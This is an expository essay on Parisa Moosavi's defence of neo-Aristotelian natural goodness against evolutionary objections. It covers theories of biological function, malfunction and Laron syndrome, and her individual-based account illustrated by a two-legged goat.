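# Parisa Moosavi on biological function, natural goodness and what can have a good of its own

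## Virtue as natural goodness, and the objection from biology

The philosopher Parisa Moosavi defends neo-Aristotelian naturalism, the view that moral virtue is good in a human being in the way that deep roots are good in an oak. Philippa Foot gave the view its best-known form in *Natural Goodness* (2001), building on work by her former student Michael Thompson. Moosavi's contribution mostly concerns plants and animals. Roots can be good for an oak only if the oak has a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Critics doubt that this idea is compatible with modern biology. Moosavi argues that it is, and has since used the same reasoning to ask whether a machine could have a good of its own.

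### Foot and Thompson on natural goodness

Natural goodness, in Foot's sense, is the goodness of a living thing's parts, features or acts, judged by its own form of life and not by anyone else's interests. When a botanist calls an oak's roots good because they are deep and sturdy, the standard comes from the way oaks live, even if a builder who wants the tree gone would prefer shallow roots. Foot held that moral evaluations "share a basic logical structure and status" with evaluations of this kind. She offered this view as an alternative to G. E. Moore's theory that goodness is a non-natural property, and to theories on which moral judgments express attitudes and state no facts. Micah Lott (2018) notes in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that Foot's intended title for *Natural Goodness* was at first *The Grammar of Goodness*, where "grammar" means the logical connections among such judgments.

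The shared structure allows for very different content. Human beings act on some conception of what is good, so their reasoning about what to do can go well or badly. Foot counted vice as a defect in this reasoning, much as an inability to see in the dark is a defect in an owl. As a result, she regarded an inability to reproduce as a defect in a human being but denied that choosing to remain childless is a defective choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) points out.

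To say what an oak's form of life requires, Foot relied on Thompson, who started from sentences found in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "bobcats breed in the spring" and "oak trees have deep and sturdy ...". Thompson called these sentences natural-historical judgments, and called the kind of life they describe a life-form. The statement about bobcats is not universal, since a bobcat that does not breed in the spring does not refute it, and it does not report what most bobcats do either. *Are life forms real?* (Lockhart and Lott 2024) takes an example from a scientific book on the monarch butterfly, which states that all monarchs go through five larval stages and then mentions studies in which over 90 per cent of them died as eggs or larvae. The sentence about the five stages would be plainly false as a statistic, but it describes how a monarch develops when nothing interrupts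 the process.

A generic statement about a kind can remain true when an individual doesn't fit it, and the exception is then a defect in that individual. If the nine-banded armadillo has four legs, one with three is missing a leg. Observation can still correct these statements, as when people who believed that bats are blind learned that bats can see.

Some generic statements support no verdict of this sort. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true, but a mosquito without the virus is not defective. Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* (2019), attributes the difference to the way "in order to" connects natural-historical judgments with one another. Foot had made the point with two birds. The male peacock has a brightly coloured tail in order to attract mates, so a peacock without one is defective. The blue tit has a round blue patch on its head, but Foot thought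 the patch played no part in how the bird lives, so a blue tit without it is not defective. Levy (2009) presents this as Foot's correction of Thompson, who Foot thought had not isolated the propositions that yield evaluations.

The judgments about a life-form, linked by "in order to", together describe what it is for such a creature to flourish, or do well as the kind of thing it is. Flourishing need not involve feeling. For plants and animals, it is roughly maintaining themselves and reproducing in the way characteristic of their kind. On this view, a part has a function when it plays a role in that characteristic life. The neo-Aristotelians admit that the account is circular, because describing a characteristic life already requires talking about functions.

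### FitzPatrick's objection

William FitzPatrick argued against this notion of function in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) and later restated the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. An account of function has to separate what a trait is for from what it merely happens to do, even where the accident is a useful one.
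2. The history of natural selection supplies a non-arbitrary way of doing so. Pumping helped to shape and preserve hearts, and the noise did not.
3. On the gene-centred picture of selection that FitzPatrick takes from Richard Dawkins and others, genes become more common through their effects on organisms. The ultimate end of an organism's traits is therefore the replication of its genes, and a trait's function is its non-accidental role in promoting that end.
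4. Effects that spread genes often benefit the organism, but nothing guarantees it.
5. Biological functions are therefore not, in general, about the organism's welfare or flourishing, and an account that defines them by flourishing is false.

The fourth step rests on cases, and the best known is the elephant seal. Males fight for exclusive control of a harem, and females mate only with the dominant male. Males that fight tend to leave more offspring, so genes that tend to produce the fighting have displaced the alternatives. The fighting therefore has a function by FitzPatrick's test, even though it injures the seals and sometimes kills them.

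FitzPatrick's elephant seal example is weaker than it looks, because it relies on an everyday idea of welfare, which suits a sentient animal but is not the idea Foot was using. Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, replied on Foot's behalf. As Moosavi reports the reply, pain and injury do not show that the fights are bad for the seals in Foot's sense, since reproduction is part of a seal's flourishing and the fights promote it.

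FitzPatrick's discussion of ants is harder to answer. In some colonies, the queen and the sterile female workers favour different ratios of males to females among the young. The queen is equally related to sons and daughters, but workers whose mother mated only once are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers, so genes acting in the workers can spread more if the ratio is skewed towards females. The workers' behaviour in skewing the ratio has an evolutionary function, but it does not raise the reproductive output of the individual or the colony, so counting reproduction as part of flourishing does not answer the objection. Saying that an ant flourishes whenever its genes spread would separate flourishing from the ant's doing well.

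That response would also undermine the ethics. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* (2018), explains why by setting out the argument that Foot's project needs. The norms of natural goodness in plants and animals are natural. The norms of natural goodness in human life are of the same kind, so they are natural too. Moral norms are among these human norms, so moral norms are natural. If gene replication sets the standard for oaks and ants, nobody will dispute the first premise, but the standard no longer resembles one that could include justice. If flourishing sets the standard, it does resemble one that could include justice, but we again have reason to doubt that oaks and ants really flourish.

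Moosavi finds the same tension in an objection that philosophers usually discuss separately. Elijah Millgram, Chrisoula Andreou and Scott Woodcock asked what natural goodness in humans would be if science settled the question, and cited research that presents infanticide, the pursuit of dominance and hostility to outsiders as adaptive. Other scholars have disputed some of that research, but Moosavi does not rely on those disputes, because it would be a strange coincidence if better research supported exactly the virtues people already believe in. Lott answered that knowledge of human good comes from practical reason, not empirical science. Moosavi thinks this answer protects the content of morality but does not explain why the resulting view should be called naturalism.

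In *John Hacker-Wright (ed.): Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, a review of the volume that contains Moosavi's 2018 paper, Settegast observes that Foot's early critics interpreted talk of species and life-forms in terms of scientific biology. Moosavi grants that this misreads Foot's account of human good, but thinks the critics had a reason for it. Foot and Hursthouse presented their theories as naturalistic, and that description depends on claims about oaks and owls that biology can examine.

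### Whether biology already presupposes life-forms

Foot had said in a footnote that "function" in *Natural Goodness* does not have the sense it has in evolutionary biology. John Hacker-Wright and Lott built on this. Lott argued that the neo-Aristotelian notion can distinguish functions from lucky accidents without appeal to history, because a feature has a function only if it plays a part in the characteristic life cycle. That meets the demand in FitzPatrick's first step, but it does not show that anything in nature fits the notion. Hacker-Wright and Lott turned to an argument of Thompson's to show this.

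Lockhart and Lott give the argument in three steps. To see something as alive is to see it as undergoing vital processes such as digesting, hunting or reproducing. A physical and chemical description of an event does not determine which vital process it is. For example, the same kind of cell division is reproduction in an amoeba and self-maintenance in a horse. So one must already be thinking of the individual as a member of some kind of living thing, whose way of life determines which vital processes it is undergoing. Anyone who thinks of it this way has a standard by which it can be sound or defective.

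Hacker-Wright and Lott concluded that evolutionary biologists must also rely on the concept of a life-form. Biologists study organisms, and they cannot recognize something as an organism without making the kind of judgment Thompson described. Hacker-Wright added that even a judgment about an animal's evolutionary fitness is about a member of a life-form.

Moosavi thinks this argument is far too quick. A science may later abandon the concept that first defined its subject. Organic chemistry began as the study of compounds found in living things, which seemed less stable than other compounds, and chemists attributed the difference to a vital force. They later found that the same compounds could be obtained from non-living sources. Chemists then redefined their subject as compounds containing a significant amount of carbon, and organic chemistry no longer distinguishes between the living and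 the non-living. Similarly, people tend to assume that a moving body needs something to keep it moving. This assumption works well enough in daily life, but it is false in Newton's physics.

Lott also suggested that the concept of a gene presupposes a life-form, just as the concept of a leg does. Moosavi replies that this may be true of the everyday concept, but that biologists need not mention a life-form if they define genes by their capacity to replicate and their immediate role in making proteins.

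A defender could answer that organic chemistry stopped being about living things, and that the same may be true of a biology that deals only with genes. Moosavi grants that no science captures every aspect of reality. But "cats have four legs" is no more meant to explain what makes a cat alive than a claim in evolutionary biology is, and Moosavi sees no reason to exempt it from scientific correction. If the gene-centred picture leaves something out, the evidence for that has to come from evolutionary theory or another branch of biology, such as ecology or the study of animal behaviour. The chemical example shows only that a science can lose its founding concept, which leaves open whether biology has lost the organism.

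### Looking for the organism

Moosavi took up that question in *Is the Neo-Aristotelian Concept of Organism Presupposed in Biology?* (2020). The paper begins with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century union of Darwin's theory with genetics. Darwin wanted to explain why organisms change and how they come to fit their surroundings. In 1937, Theodosius Dobzhansky defined evolution as a change in the genetic composition of populations.

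Two ideas led to the change of subject. August Weismann distinguished the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm from the rest of the body, and held that nothing an animal acquires during its life passes into its offspring's genes. On that view, a bodily change without a genetic one has no lasting effect on evolution. Biologists also came to define an adaptation as a trait that evolved by natural selection, whereas Darwin's readers would have taken the word to mean a good fit between a creature and its environment.

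Organisms might still be part of the explanation. In a herd of zebras, for example, the faster animals escape predators because of their legs. Moosavi replies that the theory abstracts from this. Douglas Futuyma, whose textbook Moosavi relies on, grants that genotypes differ in fitness only because bodies and behaviour differ, but holds that those differences have no evolutionary effect unless the genotypes differ too. The organism is therefore neither what the theory explains nor part of its explanation.

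This is probably the most disputable step in the paper. A theory can leave a factor out of its equations while still depending on it. The standard recipe for natural selection refers to survival and reproduction, and Thompson holds that whether a given cell division is reproduction can be determined only by reference to a life-form. Hacker-Wright and Lott might do better to press that point than the one about genes, though they would still have to show that biologists use "reproduction" in Thompson's sense.

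Moosavi looks instead to research on how organisms develop. Mary Jane West-Eberhard, who studies the role of development in evolution, describes a goat born without forelegs that learned to walk and run on its hind legs. Its hind limbs grew large, its spine curved and its neck thickened, with little or no genetic change. West-Eberhard holds that new traits generally begin this way, when a developing organism responds to a new input, which may be a mutation or a change in the environment. Genetic change follows if selection favours the trait.

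An experiment by C. H. Waddington, published in 1953, shows how such a trait could become hereditary. He exposed fruit-fly pupae to a heat shock, and some of the adults emerged with a small vein across the wing broken or missing. After many generations of breeding from the affected flies, the abnormality appeared even without the shock. The shock had exposed genetic differences that have no visible effect in normal development, so selection could then act on them.

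Biologists disagree about how far this should change evolutionary theory. In a 2014 exchange in *Nature*, one group called for an urgent revision and another answered that all was well. Sceptics say that few cases like Waddington's have been recorded outside the laboratory, and that an explanation of evolutionary change can ignore how variation arises as long as it is heritable. Moosavi therefore puts more weight on developmental biology itself. Biologists in that field increasingly hold that a genetic programme alone does not account for development, and that properties of the whole organism, such as its ability to adjust to a missing limb, help to explain it. Baedke (2025), in *The Organism*, reports a wider comeback of the organism in the biological and biomedical sciences after decades in which the gene dominated.

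Showing that organisms have a role in biological explanation is not enough to establish the concept of a life-form. A biologist can say that a goat's body adjusts as a whole without saying that the goat does well by adjusting, and Moosavi acknowledges that connecting the adjustment to flourishing would take a further argument.

Lockhart and Lott try to narrow the gap between natural-historical judgments and biology by reading a research article from the journal *Cell*, chosen more or less at random, on the protein mesh beneath the membrane of pigs' red blood cells. The article describes what the mesh does and how its structure enables it to do so. If a disease deformed the mesh in 99 per cent of domestic pigs, there would be no reason to retract the article. This is better evidence than a claim about what biologists must be thinking, because it comes from what they write, and it makes it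 hard to dismiss natural-historical judgments as folk biology. But one article cannot show that biology needs such judgments, and, as Lockhart and Lott acknowledge, it does not decide between theories of function. Someone who holds the selected-effect account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it, can accept every sentence about the pigs' blood cells and add that the history of selection makes those sentences true.

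## The 2019 argument that biological functions presuppose welfare

Moosavi's 2019 paper, *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, is about the choice between theories of function. Both sides of the dispute over Foot had mostly assumed that the selected-effect account was the only respectable theory of function in biology. Moosavi thinks biologists also use a second concept of function, and that this one depends on the idea of an organism doing well.

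1. Biologists explain some traits by functions that consist in a part's contribution to the upkeep of its own organism.
2. Causal conditions alone do not determine which self-maintaining systems have parts with such functions. The system must also have a good of its own.
3. Causal conditions do not determine what that good consists in either, because an organism can maintain itself well or badly.
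4. What counts as maintaining itself well depends on what it is for an organism of that kind to flourish.
5. These functions therefore presuppose flourishing, and biologists need the concept of flourishing to understand living things.

### Three accounts of what a heart is for

On the dispositional account, which Robert Cummins put forward in 1975, a part's function is what it currently contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Pumping is a function of the heart because it contributes to the body's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen. But the heart's sound also contributes to the body's capacity to reveal its condition to a doctor with a stethoscope, and it is hard to see how the account could exclude this as a function. Moosavi's main complaint is that the choice of capacity seems to depend on the investigator's interests. The account also has trouble with a stopped heart,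 since a part that contributes nothing seems to have no function to fail at. A defender can compare the stopped heart with other hearts, but then has to say which hearts to include and how many of them must pump.

The selected-effect account avoids both problems, since selection favoured hearts for their pumping and not for their sound, and a stopped heart fails to do what hearts were selected to do. Moosavi objects that the account is too narrow. Physiologists and neuroscientists who ask what an organ does are mainly interested in its present effects, and they can often answer without knowing its evolutionary history. Moosavi also cites Ulrich Krohs, who argued that researchers in newer work on development and evolution ascribe functions to traits whether or not the traits originated as adaptations.

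The organizational account starts from the fact that a living body has to keep rebuilding itself. A heart circulates blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and removes waste, helping the body repair its tissues, including the heart. The heart therefore contributes to its own persistence by contributing to the body's, and that is why circulating blood is its function. Peter McLaughlin, whose book *What Functions Explain* (2001) Moosavi draws on, points out that this feedback explains how the effects of a particular heart keep that same heart in existence, whereas natural selection explains only how the effects of earlier hearts led to later ones.

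The organizational account does not obviously cover every function. The philosopher of biology Garson (2017) points out in *Against Organizational Functions* that a bee's sting does nothing to preserve itself. Moosavi can accept this, having claimed only that the account captures one concept biology cannot do without. The selected-effect account still has a role in explanations of evolution.

### Why causal conditions ascribe too many functions

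Many organizational theorists want a reductionist account of function, one that states the conditions for having a function wholly in non-evaluative terms. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno developed the fullest version, which has two conditions. The first is organizational closure, a circular causal relation between a system's overall pattern and its small-scale processes, in which the system's activity is necessary, but not sufficient, for its continued existence. A candle flame has closure because its heat vaporizes the wax that feeds it. But the parts of a flame don't have functions, so Mossio, Saborido and Moreno added a second condition, organizational differentiation. A differentiated system produces distinct structures in different places, and each makes its own contribution to the whole, as a heart and a kidney do.

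Garson's counterexample is panic disorder. According to the psychologist David Clark, a panic attack begins when someone takes a bodily sensation for a sign of catastrophe. For example, a yoga posture makes someone slightly light-headed, and they think a heart attack is starting. After one attack, the person watches for unusual sensations and so notices more of them. They also avoid the posture, so they never find out that it is harmless. The vigilance and the false belief bring on further attacks, and the attacks reinforce both. The disorder thus meets both conditions, but clinicians describe it as involving dysfunctions. It would also be odd to say that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

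Garson uses the same case against Gerhard Schlosser, who had required that a system be able to restore a given state in different ways in different circumstances. This requirement excludes a well-known example of Christopher Boorse's, in which a leaking hose emits a gas that knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it. The leak persists because of its effect, but in only one way. The requirement does not exclude panic disorder, which can persist in several ways.

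Garson concludes that philosophers should give up the organizational theory of function. Moosavi keeps the theory and adds a condition. Mark Bedau had argued that any account will ascribe functions too widely unless it requires them to benefit someone or something. McLaughlin specified that the beneficiary is the self-maintaining system the part belongs to. This is the value-based account. A body benefits from the pumping of its heart, whereas a panic disorder cannot benefit from anything, and the person who has it is worse off.

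Garson had already rejected McLaughlin's condition. McLaughlin does not explain at length what it is for a system to have a good, and Garson suspects that any careful explanation would go beyond a naturalistic theory, since many philosophers think such a theory must use only value-neutral terms. Moosavi sees no reason to exclude value in advance. If biologists' functional explanations commit them to beneficiaries, that commitment is what McLaughlin called "the metaphysical price" of the explanations, and scientists have to decide whether to accept it.

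A simpler repair would be to say that a part has a function only if it helps the whole organism persist or reproduce. Panic attacks typically do neither. Garson considers this and replies that organizational theorists want a general theory, which some of them also apply to ecosystems. That reply does little to help Moosavi, who needs an account only of living things. A reductionist would still have to say in causal terms what an organism is. One candidate is a later version of closure, described by Corti (2023) in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, which concerns constraints, meaning things that influence a process without being changed by it. An enzyme speeds up a reaction in this way, and the cell produces the enzyme using other constraints. A panic disorder does not make the nerve cells it depends on. The case may therefore show only that the original conditions were too weak,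 in which case the argument depends more on malfunction.

### Doing well and merely persisting

A reductionist could grant that organisms have a good but say that it consists in their continued existence. Welfare would then be a causal matter after all, and violence or deceit could count as functioning well if it helped a person survive. Moosavi answers that this leaves no room for malfunction. A heart that beats irregularly still circulates blood, which helps keep the body alive. If an organism's good were only its continued existence, that heart would be working well, and a heart that contributed nothing would have no function at all.

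Saborido and Moreno tried to explain malfunction causally. An organism can maintain itself in different ways, for instance when resting or when fleeing danger, and a defective part may prevent it from switching between them. Moreno and Mossio give the example of a coronary artery that cannot widen enough when danger makes the heart pump faster. On this account, a malfunctioning part reduces the organism's range of viability, the range of circumstances in which it can stay alive.

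Moosavi asks what the reduced range should be compared with. It cannot be the organism's own earlier range, since the organism may have been defective from the start. It cannot be an unlimited range either, because healthy humans cannot breathe under water and sloths are not defective for being slower than deer. A third possibility is the widest range the part could allow, given the structure of the rest of the body. But other parts may be defective too, and the causal description does not distinguish legitimate limits from defects.

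Moosavi then argues that viability is the wrong measure. People with Laron syndrome, an inherited disorder in which the body does not respond to growth hormone, are very short, often obese, and prone to neurological and metabolic problems. Yet the studies Moosavi cites suggest that they have a normal life span and a significantly lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still say that their receptors malfunction, not that they are doing a good job of resisting growth hormone and preventing disease. Moosavi argues that this is because the condition hinders growth and development, which are also part of a human being's doing well. On this view, self-maintenance is one aspect of flourishing, and the other aspects limit what counts as maintaining oneself well.

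The example is less decisive than Moosavi suggests. People with the syndrome have a normal life span, not a longer one, and their metabolic problems may well limit the circumstances in which they can live, so it is unclear whether the syndrome raises viability overall. The doctors' verdict also follows from theories that don't mention welfare. Natural selection presumably preserved the receptors because they responded to growth hormone, so an unresponsive receptor is defective on a selection-based account. It is also defective on Boorse's biostatistical account, which compares a part with what is typical for the species, age and sex. The example is mainly a problem for organizational theorists who want survival to be the only standard.

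### Why biology cannot say what virtue is

Moosavi argues that even if biological functions presuppose flourishing and human flourishing includes virtue, biologists could not find out what virtue is, because organizational functions concern only self-maintenance. Flourishing in Foot's sense also includes development and reproduction, and Rosalind Hursthouse adds enjoyment and freedom from pain for some animals. Human goods also depend on one another. The good of having children, for example, depends partly on parents' love and ambition for them and on the special role of grandparents. Moosavi largely accepts Lott's answer that knowledge of human good comes from practical reason. Lott adds that only a virtuous person has this knowledge in full.

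Moosavi therefore has to explain why anyone should consult biology at all. Many ethical naturalists define the natural as whatever the natural sciences study. Neo-Aristotelians instead call their view naturalist because they think moral evaluation has the same form as the evaluation of plants and animals. Biology can provide a test of whether living things can be evaluated in that way. It does not have to supply the standards for evaluating humans, so Moosavi can agree with Thompson that ethics is not "a sub-discipline of biology".

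The opposite worry is that, if other aspects of flourishing limit what counts as good self-maintenance, biologists might need to know what virtue is before they could say what a kidney is for. Moosavi replies that they need only partial knowledge of these aspects. A physiologist may have to assume that human beings need consciousness and memory, but does not need a theory of justice. Psychologists may need more. If empathy is essential to moral development, a psychopath's lack of empathy is not proper functioning, however much it helps the psychopath survive. Moosavi accepts that researchers on psychopathy should consider what philosophers say about moral development. This leaves ethics independent of biology but makes some of psychology depend on ethics. A psychiatrist who hoped to classify psychopathy without taking a moral position would probably see this as a larger concession than Moosavi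 does.

### Can a causal account do the same work?

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the 2019 argument. Corti mentions the paper in a footnote, and Barandiaran's *Organizational accounts of malfunction* (2025) cites it in passing as an application of organizational ideas to ethics. Both works are still relevant to whether the argument succeeds.

Barandiaran tries to give the causal account of malfunction that Moosavi thinks is missing. He first criticizes the account of Saborido, Moreno and Mossio for excluding ordinary cases, such as a coronary artery that restricts blood flow in someone at rest. His alternative uses a simplified model of a cell, with one variable for the concentration of its metabolites and another for its supply of food. The model has three regions:

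- In the viable region, the cell will survive if its food supply stays constant.
- In the precarious region, the cell is alive but will die unless the supply increases.
- In the terminal region, the cell is still alive, but no increase can save it.

Each point in the precarious region has a minimum constant rate of change that would keep the cell from dying. Barandiaran calls these requirements the normative field. A part functions properly when its activity changes things in the required direction and fast enough. It "subfunctions" if the direction is right but the change is too slow, and malfunctions if its activity goes against the requirement or is unrelated to it.

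This answers the question about a benchmark well. The comparison is with what this organism needs to stay alive, so it doesn't depend on an ideal organism or the organism's own past. A sloth that does not need to outrun a deer is not defective for being slow. Barandiaran can also account for damage that the body makes up for. When one kidney fails, the other filters more blood and the person may feel well, but over time the strain scars the remaining kidney.

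However, the normative field is defined by the avoidance of death. If Laron syndrome does not bring death closer, Barandiaran would have to deny that the receptors malfunction or find another reason to say that they do. The same choice arises for infertility in an otherwise healthy animal, unless the account treats the lineage as the system that maintains itself.

A reductionist might do better with more than one goal. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini propose that functions are contributions to goals, and they begin from how organs help an organism survive, grow and reproduce. If growth is a goal, a reductionist can say that the receptors in Laron syndrome fail to make a contribution they should make, without appealing to flourishing. Moosavi would presumably ask why growth counts as a goal. Hundertmark (2026), who holds that every limitation of health involves a limitation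 of ability, faces a similar question about which abilities are relevant to health, since not all of them are.

Corti's criticism is more general. Organizational theorists often argue that a part ought to behave in a certain way because otherwise the system would cease to exist. Corti replies that a fact about what a system needs in order to exist does not entail that anything ought to happen. If that is right, the objection also applies to the normative field, since the model shows what would prevent the cell's death but not that its death would be a failure. Li (2026), in *Relational Normativity*, likewise denies that an organism's self-maintaining structure is enough to explain why its heart ought to pump.

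These criticisms support Moosavi's claim that causal conditions are not enough, but Corti suggests a different remedy. Biologists could stipulate the connection between organization and norms by defining a part's function as what the organism's persistence requires of it. Moosavi, following McLaughlin, answers that such a definition achieves nothing unless biologists adopt it and keep to it when someone produces a counterexample. They might do so, as chemists did when they redefined organic chemistry. Whether biology needs the concept of welfare may therefore depend partly on which judgments about function biologists would give up to keep such a definition.

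### From presupposing welfare to having it

Even if biologists cannot avoid assuming that organisms have a welfare, that does not settle whether organisms do have one. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, distinguishes several attitudes to the language of purpose in biology. An error theorist thinks this language is mistaken, a realist thinks it describes something real, and someone who accepts it as a method can use it in research without deciding which of them is right. The methodological attitude is compatible with everything Moosavi shows about what biologists presuppose.

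Moosavi goes further on the grounds that biology cannot explain living things without the concept, which suggests that the concept represents their nature accurately. This principle is reasonable for concepts that help to explain something, but it is doubtful that welfare does. A heart is present because it circulates blood, which helps to repair the body, including the heart. Requiring a beneficiary settles which of these causal loops deserve to be called functional, but adds nothing to the explanation of how they work. Barandiaran similarly holds that the fulfilment of a function has causal significance, not the function as such. Moosavi could answer that a distinction biologists cannot do without is also evidence about the world. That argument is weaker than the one from explanation, because people may need a distinction for practical reasons, as doctors do when they decide what to treat.

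The step from self-maintenance to flourishing is also less secure than the steps before it. Moosavi proposes it in the absence of a successful reductive account, so it weakens if an account like Barandiaran's succeeds. The irregular heart shows that biologists need some standard of maintaining oneself well, and Laron syndrome gives some reason to include growth in that standard. Neither example shows that the standard includes acting on good reasons. Moosavi concludes only that if human flourishing requires a life of virtue, as neo-Aristotelians hold, then no character trait that conflicts with such a life functions well. Someone who thinks human flourishing consists only of survival, growth and reproduction could accept everything Moosavi says about hearts and receptors and still believe that deceit sometimes functions well.

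## A standard set by the individual organism

The 2019 argument appeals to what it is for an organism of a certain kind to flourish. In a later paper, *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, Moosavi argues that the standard should come from the individual organism instead. Moosavi keeps Foot's general concept of natural goodness but rejects Foot and Thompson's definition of it in terms of a species and its characteristic life.

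### The species-based definition

Moosavi calls the view of Foot and Thompson the natural-historical account and states it as a definition. A feature of an organism is naturally good if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Genericity.** A true generic statement ascribes the feature to the organism's life-form, as "bobcats hunt at dawn and dusk" does.
2. **Teleology.** The life-form has the feature in order to achieve another natural good, and has some further natural good in order to achieve the feature. Bobcats hunt at dawn and dusk in order to stalk prey with stealth, and they have sharp eyesight in order to hunt at those times.
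3. **Independence.** These "in order to" statements can be true even if nobody has ever made a judgment about the life-form.

The teleology condition requires that a feature serve other features of the organism and that other features serve it. The second requirement is there for cases like a breed of sheep that overheats unless people shear it. Short summer wool is typical of the breed and keeps the sheep cool, but nothing else about the sheep is a means to having short wool, so an unshorn sheep is badly off but not defective. The independence condition excludes artifacts, because it cannot be true that cars have a carburettor in order to burn fuel unless someone has made a judgment of that kind about cars.

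The teleology condition also mentions natural goods, and Moosavi uses volcanoes to show why it must. Geologists speak of a volcano's life cycle, in which it forms, becomes active, erupts and goes extinct. True generic statements describe these stages, and the later stages depend causally on the earlier ones. If "in order to" meant only causal dependence, volcanoes would form in order to erupt, and one that never erupted would be defective. Moosavi thinks this is wrong because nothing in the cycle is good for the volcano. The definition therefore has to take some goods as given, such as the development, self-maintenance and reproduction that Foot ascribed to plants and animals.

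Genericity then helps to identify more specific goods. Lott imagined a tiger that survives because the fur on its face reminds a hunter of his mother. Tigers do not typically have such fur, and such fur does not typically save them, whereas running fast is typical of tigers and typically helps them catch prey. Any replacement for genericity must also distinguish these two cases.

### Slijper's goat

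Moosavi's main evidence that genericity sometimes gives the wrong result is the two-legged goat that West-Eberhard discusses. The morphologist E. J. Slijper described the goat in 1942, and Moosavi names it Hopper. Hopper had large hind limbs, a curved spine, a thick neck, a ribcage flattened from back to belly, and collarbones and shoulder blades that lay towards its back. This anatomy allowed it to stay upright and hop on its hind legs. It lived for a year and died in an accident unrelated to its condition.

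"Goats have four legs" meets all three conditions, so Hopper is defective on the natural-historical account. Someone might defend this verdict by saying that Hopper was probably slower than other goats. Moosavi replies that the verdict would be the same if Hopper had been just as fast, because hopping would still not be how goats characteristically move. The account also does not count Hopper's swayed back as an advantage, although it helped Hopper to stand and would be a defect in most other goats.

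Weakening the generic statement to "goats have at least two legs" would not rescue the natural-historical account, because an ordinary goat that had lost a leg would then not be defective either. The account could instead treat bipedal goats as a sub-kind with its own standard, since it can allow for the distinct forms that biologists recognize within a species. But Hopper may have been the only goat of its form. If one animal can establish a sub-kind, so can the tiger with the lucky face, and the account can no longer separate characteristic features from accidents.

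Moosavi attributes the problem to what Thompson called the rejection of individualism. Thompson held that nothing in an individual, taken by itself, settles whether it is alive or what its parts are. He imagined a swamp creature that appears by cosmic accident and matches him molecule for molecule. He argued that without a wider life-form to refer to, nothing determines whether the thing on its left side is an arm or a badly deformed wing. Ho (2017), in *A Defense of Egoism*, described a standard based on the individual's own nature as an option that nobody had yet developed.

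A defender of Thompson could accept that Hopper was defective and add that it coped remarkably well. Hopper's spine could be a good response to a defect, like the extra work a healthy kidney does when the other one fails. Moosavi would have to reply that a four-legged goat is as irrelevant a standard for Hopper as a cheetah is for a four-legged goat. That is plausible if Hopper's body had become a working whole of a different design, but it is an intuition that a follower of Thompson need not share.

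Such cases matter more if, as West-Eberhard thinks, they are widespread. On the natural-historical account, a new form is a defect in the first animal that has it. The form may become a good once selection has spread it, although nothing about the first animal has changed.

### Walsh on means and goals

Moosavi replaces genericity with an account of purpose from the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh. Walsh starts from James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, on which a cause explains an effect if changing the cause would systematically change the effect over some range of circumstances. Walsh argues that when the effect is a goal, the means also depends on the goal in a similar way, and he calls this relation purposive invariance.

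Moosavi illustrates the idea with sweet lemons. Suppose you are walking through a market, happen to see some sweet lemons and buy them. Now suppose instead that you go to the market because you know a shop there sells them. In both cases, going to the market causes you to buy lemons, but if the shop had kept them out of sight at the back, you would have bought them only in the second case. In that case, you would also have driven if you had been short of time, or gone to another shop if the lemons had been sold there instead. Your behaviour changes in whatever way is needed to get the lemons, which is why we can explain your trip by saying that you made it in order to buy them.

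A system has a goal in this sense if it tends to reach and keep some end-state despite disturbances, either by persisting across a wide range of conditions or by responding differently to different conditions. It does not need intentions. Walsh's examples include the immune system and the body's regulation of its temperature. A system can have a goal and fail to reach it, just as you can go to the market for lemons and find them sold out.

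This test is too broad to define natural goodness, because simple physical systems also pass it. A damped pendulum returns to rest after a push, and a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Mark Bedau had used such cases to argue that causal behaviour alone does not make something goal-directed. A pendulum held to one side does not reach its resting state, but it does not fail at anything, because there was nothing good about that state. Moosavi therefore calls the pattern "perseverance", to avoid implying a real purpose, and uses it only to replace genericity.

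### The modal-explanatory account

The result is the modal-explanatory account, in which "modal" refers to what an organism would do in other circumstances. A feature is naturally good for an individual organism if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. **Teleology.** If the organism had the feature, the feature would be a means to one of the organism's other natural goods, and some further natural good of the organism would be a means to the feature. In each case, the end would explain the means in Walsh's sense, so the relation between them must show perseverance.
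2. **Independence.** Both explanations would hold independently of the goods of any other entity.

The tiger's lucky face fails the first condition because it helped once, in unusual circumstances, and nothing else in the tiger works towards producing that pattern of fur. Hopper's two-legged build passes because Hopper's spine, neck and hind limbs support hopping across many circumstances, and hopping helps it to get about and live. Four legs are no more a good for Hopper than wings are, because its anatomy is not a means to walking on four legs.

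The account also has different implications for the swamp creature. Its body would behave just as Thompson's does, so its arms are real arms, and it could be alive and have a good of its own.

Like the older definition, the new one defines natural goods by reference to other natural goods, and Moosavi acknowledges that it is not reductive. It therefore cannot show a sceptic that organisms have a good at all. Moosavi still needs the argument about biological functions to show that.

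### Finding defects without a species norm

The first condition concerns what would be true if the organism had the feature, so a feature can be good for an organism that lacks it. Suppose a tiger has lost its night vision through an injury, but its eyes may still have more rods than cones and a reflective layer behind the retina. These parts work towards seeing in the dark, which would help the tiger to hunt, so the loss is a defect. Wings might help a tiger too, but no part of a tiger works towards having them, so lacking them is not a defect. The same reasoning would presumably cover Laron syndrome, in which the body produces growth hormone but the receptors do not respond to it. The body is still working towards growth, so if growth is good for the person, the receptors are defective.

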